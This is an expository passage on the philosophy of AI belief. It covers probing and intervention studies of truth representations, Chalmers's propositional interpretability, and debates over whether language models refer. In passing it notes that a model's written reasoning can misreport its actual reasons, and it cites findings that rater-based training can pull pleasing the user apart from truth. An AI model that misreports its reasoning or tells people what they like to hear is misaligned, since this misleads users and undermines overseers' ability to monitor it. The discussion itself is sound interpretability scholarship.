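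The board game has few rules and an exact position to compare with. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) studies a case closer to ordinary belief, in which a model makes recommendations that should depend on how strongly it believes certain things. The researchers averaged the model's inner states over 500 examples in which a particular belief was strongest, and inserted the average into a new case. The model then made the recommendation that the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random vector hardly changed the recommendation, so disturbing the inner states wasn't enough to explain the effect.

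Two further results make this good evidence about whether the model uses the belief. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but inserting a different one there no longer changed the recommendation. A comparison model called OracleLM resembles the uncle whose nephew can extract good forecasts from him. Its recommendations matched the inserted belief only 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, which suggests that it didn't use the beliefs it encoded.

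Ying and colleagues got much weaker effects with truth in general. They pushed the inner states of Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions and asked it 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the correct answer, $a^+$, with a wrong answer of the same type, $a^-$:

$$\log P(a^+)-\log P(a^-)$$

Directions found for one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about five per cent more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Most of the effect came from questions where the model already favoured the right answer. The general direction therefore did badly on use, although it had done best on uniformity. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may only be a mixture of the specific directions. If so, it would be useful for monitoring a model even though the model itself does not use it.

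A successful intervention can also mislead. If we change a supposed truth state and the model outputs "False" instead of "True", we may only have changed which word it was about to produce. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes this problem for "belief states" in a technical sense, which include a prediction of the next word. The experimenters partly addressed it by changing the state in a direction that doesn't affect that prediction, and they still found a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

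Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a test that would be more convincing. We ask a model what to take out in the rain, and it recommends an umbrella over a newspaper. We then change its state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and see whether it recommends the newspaper. "Newspaper" is not the opposite of anything we changed, so the model could switch to it only by combining the altered belief with the aim of staying dry.

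### From concepts to attitudes

Even a perfect truth probe would show only which sentences a model accepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to identify propositional attitudes of every kind, including goals and degrees of confidence. He calls this "propositional interpretability".

Researchers who find that the concept of an earthquake is active in a network don't yet know whether the network represents that there has been an earthquake or that there hasn't. If they learn that it represents an earthquake as happening, they still don't know whether it believes that one is happening or is trying to cause one, and the second would be far more alarming.

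Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log couldn't be complete, because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. It could list only active or important attitudes.

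One method separates a language model's activity into millions of features, many of which seem to correspond to concepts. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge constantly. Jiahai Feng and colleagues decoded whole propositions about a small artificial world. They used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to match names with countries, so they could read off that Greg lives in Italy. Neither method shows whether a proposition is believed, wanted or merely supposed. A model's written reasoning often mentions goals, but it can misreport why the model gave its answer.

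To identify the attitude, we would have to look at what produces a state and what the state does. Suppose a robot has an inner state with the content "the door is open". If seeing an open door produces the state, and the robot then drives through, the state works like a belief. If the state occurs while the door is shut, and the robot reaches for the handle, it works like a goal. This method seems workable for robots and tool-using agents. It is much harder to apply to a model that only converses, because the same sentence can come from many combinations of belief and desire.

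Chalmers also considers a problem raised by Putnam's Twin Earth. If what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, we can't determine what a network's states are about from a complete record of the network alone. He suggests adding facts about the surroundings to that record, or writing "the clear liquid around here" in the log instead of "water". The second suggestion is enough for many predictions, but it leaves open whether the model's states are about water.

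### Whether a model's "Paris" refers to Paris

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people, and its small talk is convincing. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

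Language models now give plausible advice about bears, because their training text includes a great deal about bears and weapons, while the octopus heard only two people chatting. The argument's stronger point is that the octopus has never had any contact with bears or sticks, and good advice wouldn't change that. But most people who talk about Julius Caesar have had no contact with him either, except through other people's words.

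Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use this fact to defend reference in language models. They rely on Kripke's account of names, on which somebody names a thing and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the end of the chain can refer to Caesar while knowing almost nothing about him. Language models are trained on text written by people in such chains, so a model's "Paris" differs from the letters "Hund" that the wind scratched in the sand. Chalmers also thinks that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the words they use.

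One objection is that hearing a name isn't enough to refer to its bearer. If a woman hears the name "Paris" and gives it to her dog, she breaks the chain linking the name to the city. Kripke requires the hearer to intend to use the name as others do, and critics such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has the required intentions. A defender could answer that the close tie between a model's use of "Paris" and ours can take the place of an intention.

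Even if that is right, the argument does not show that a model thinks about what its words refer to. "Paris" in a guidebook refers to Paris, but nobody concludes that the guidebook is thinking about the city. Searle could accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about a model's words and still call the words' intentionality derived.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's inner states can be about things in the world even if the model has no camera or body. They start from the idea, familiar from the frog example, that a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so. Training is a kind of selection, since it keeps whatever improves the model's score. If the score depends only on predicting text, the states it keeps may have functions that concern only text. But developers usually train a model further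 on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer true answers, training can keep a state *because* it carries information about where Paris is, and the state then has a function that concerns the city.

This is the most promising argument for original intentionality in language models, but it brings back the disjunction problem. Raters reward what they believe or like to hear, so training might select states for tracking Paris or for tracking what people say about Paris. Ying and colleagues found that, in the largest Llama model, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on flattery before this further training and 0.62 after it. This suggests that such training can separate pleasing a user from the model's other representations of truth, though it doesn't show what the states are about. Rewards that depend directly on the world, such as whether a program runs, would avoid the raters,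 but they would give a model functions that concern programs and not Paris.

### Verdicts by theory

| Theory of content or belief | What it implies for a current language model | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator theories (Dretske's first account) | Its "Paris" state may mean only that the text mentions Paris. | Evidence that the state follows facts about the city when the wording points the other way |
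| Selection theories (Millikan) | Some states can be about the world, if training kept them because they tracked it. | Evidence that training kept them for pleasing raters or matching text |
| Interpretation (Dennett) | It has beliefs to the extent that attributing them predicts what it does, perhaps different ones in each conversation. | Failure of those predictions in new situations, or a simple description that does as well without beliefs |
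| Consciousness-based theories (Searle, Schwitzgebel) | If it can't be conscious, it has no beliefs of its own for Searle, and is at most a borderline believer for Schwitzgebel. | Good evidence that it is conscious |

Better probes and interventions could change the verdict in each of the first three rows, but they can't settle the last one by themselves. Chalmers would like to extend his log to conscious states, but he says this would probably take a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that desire can depend on consciousness too. On one theory, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. A model that couldn't feel pleasure would then want nothing, even if it had an inner state that worked exactly like a goal.
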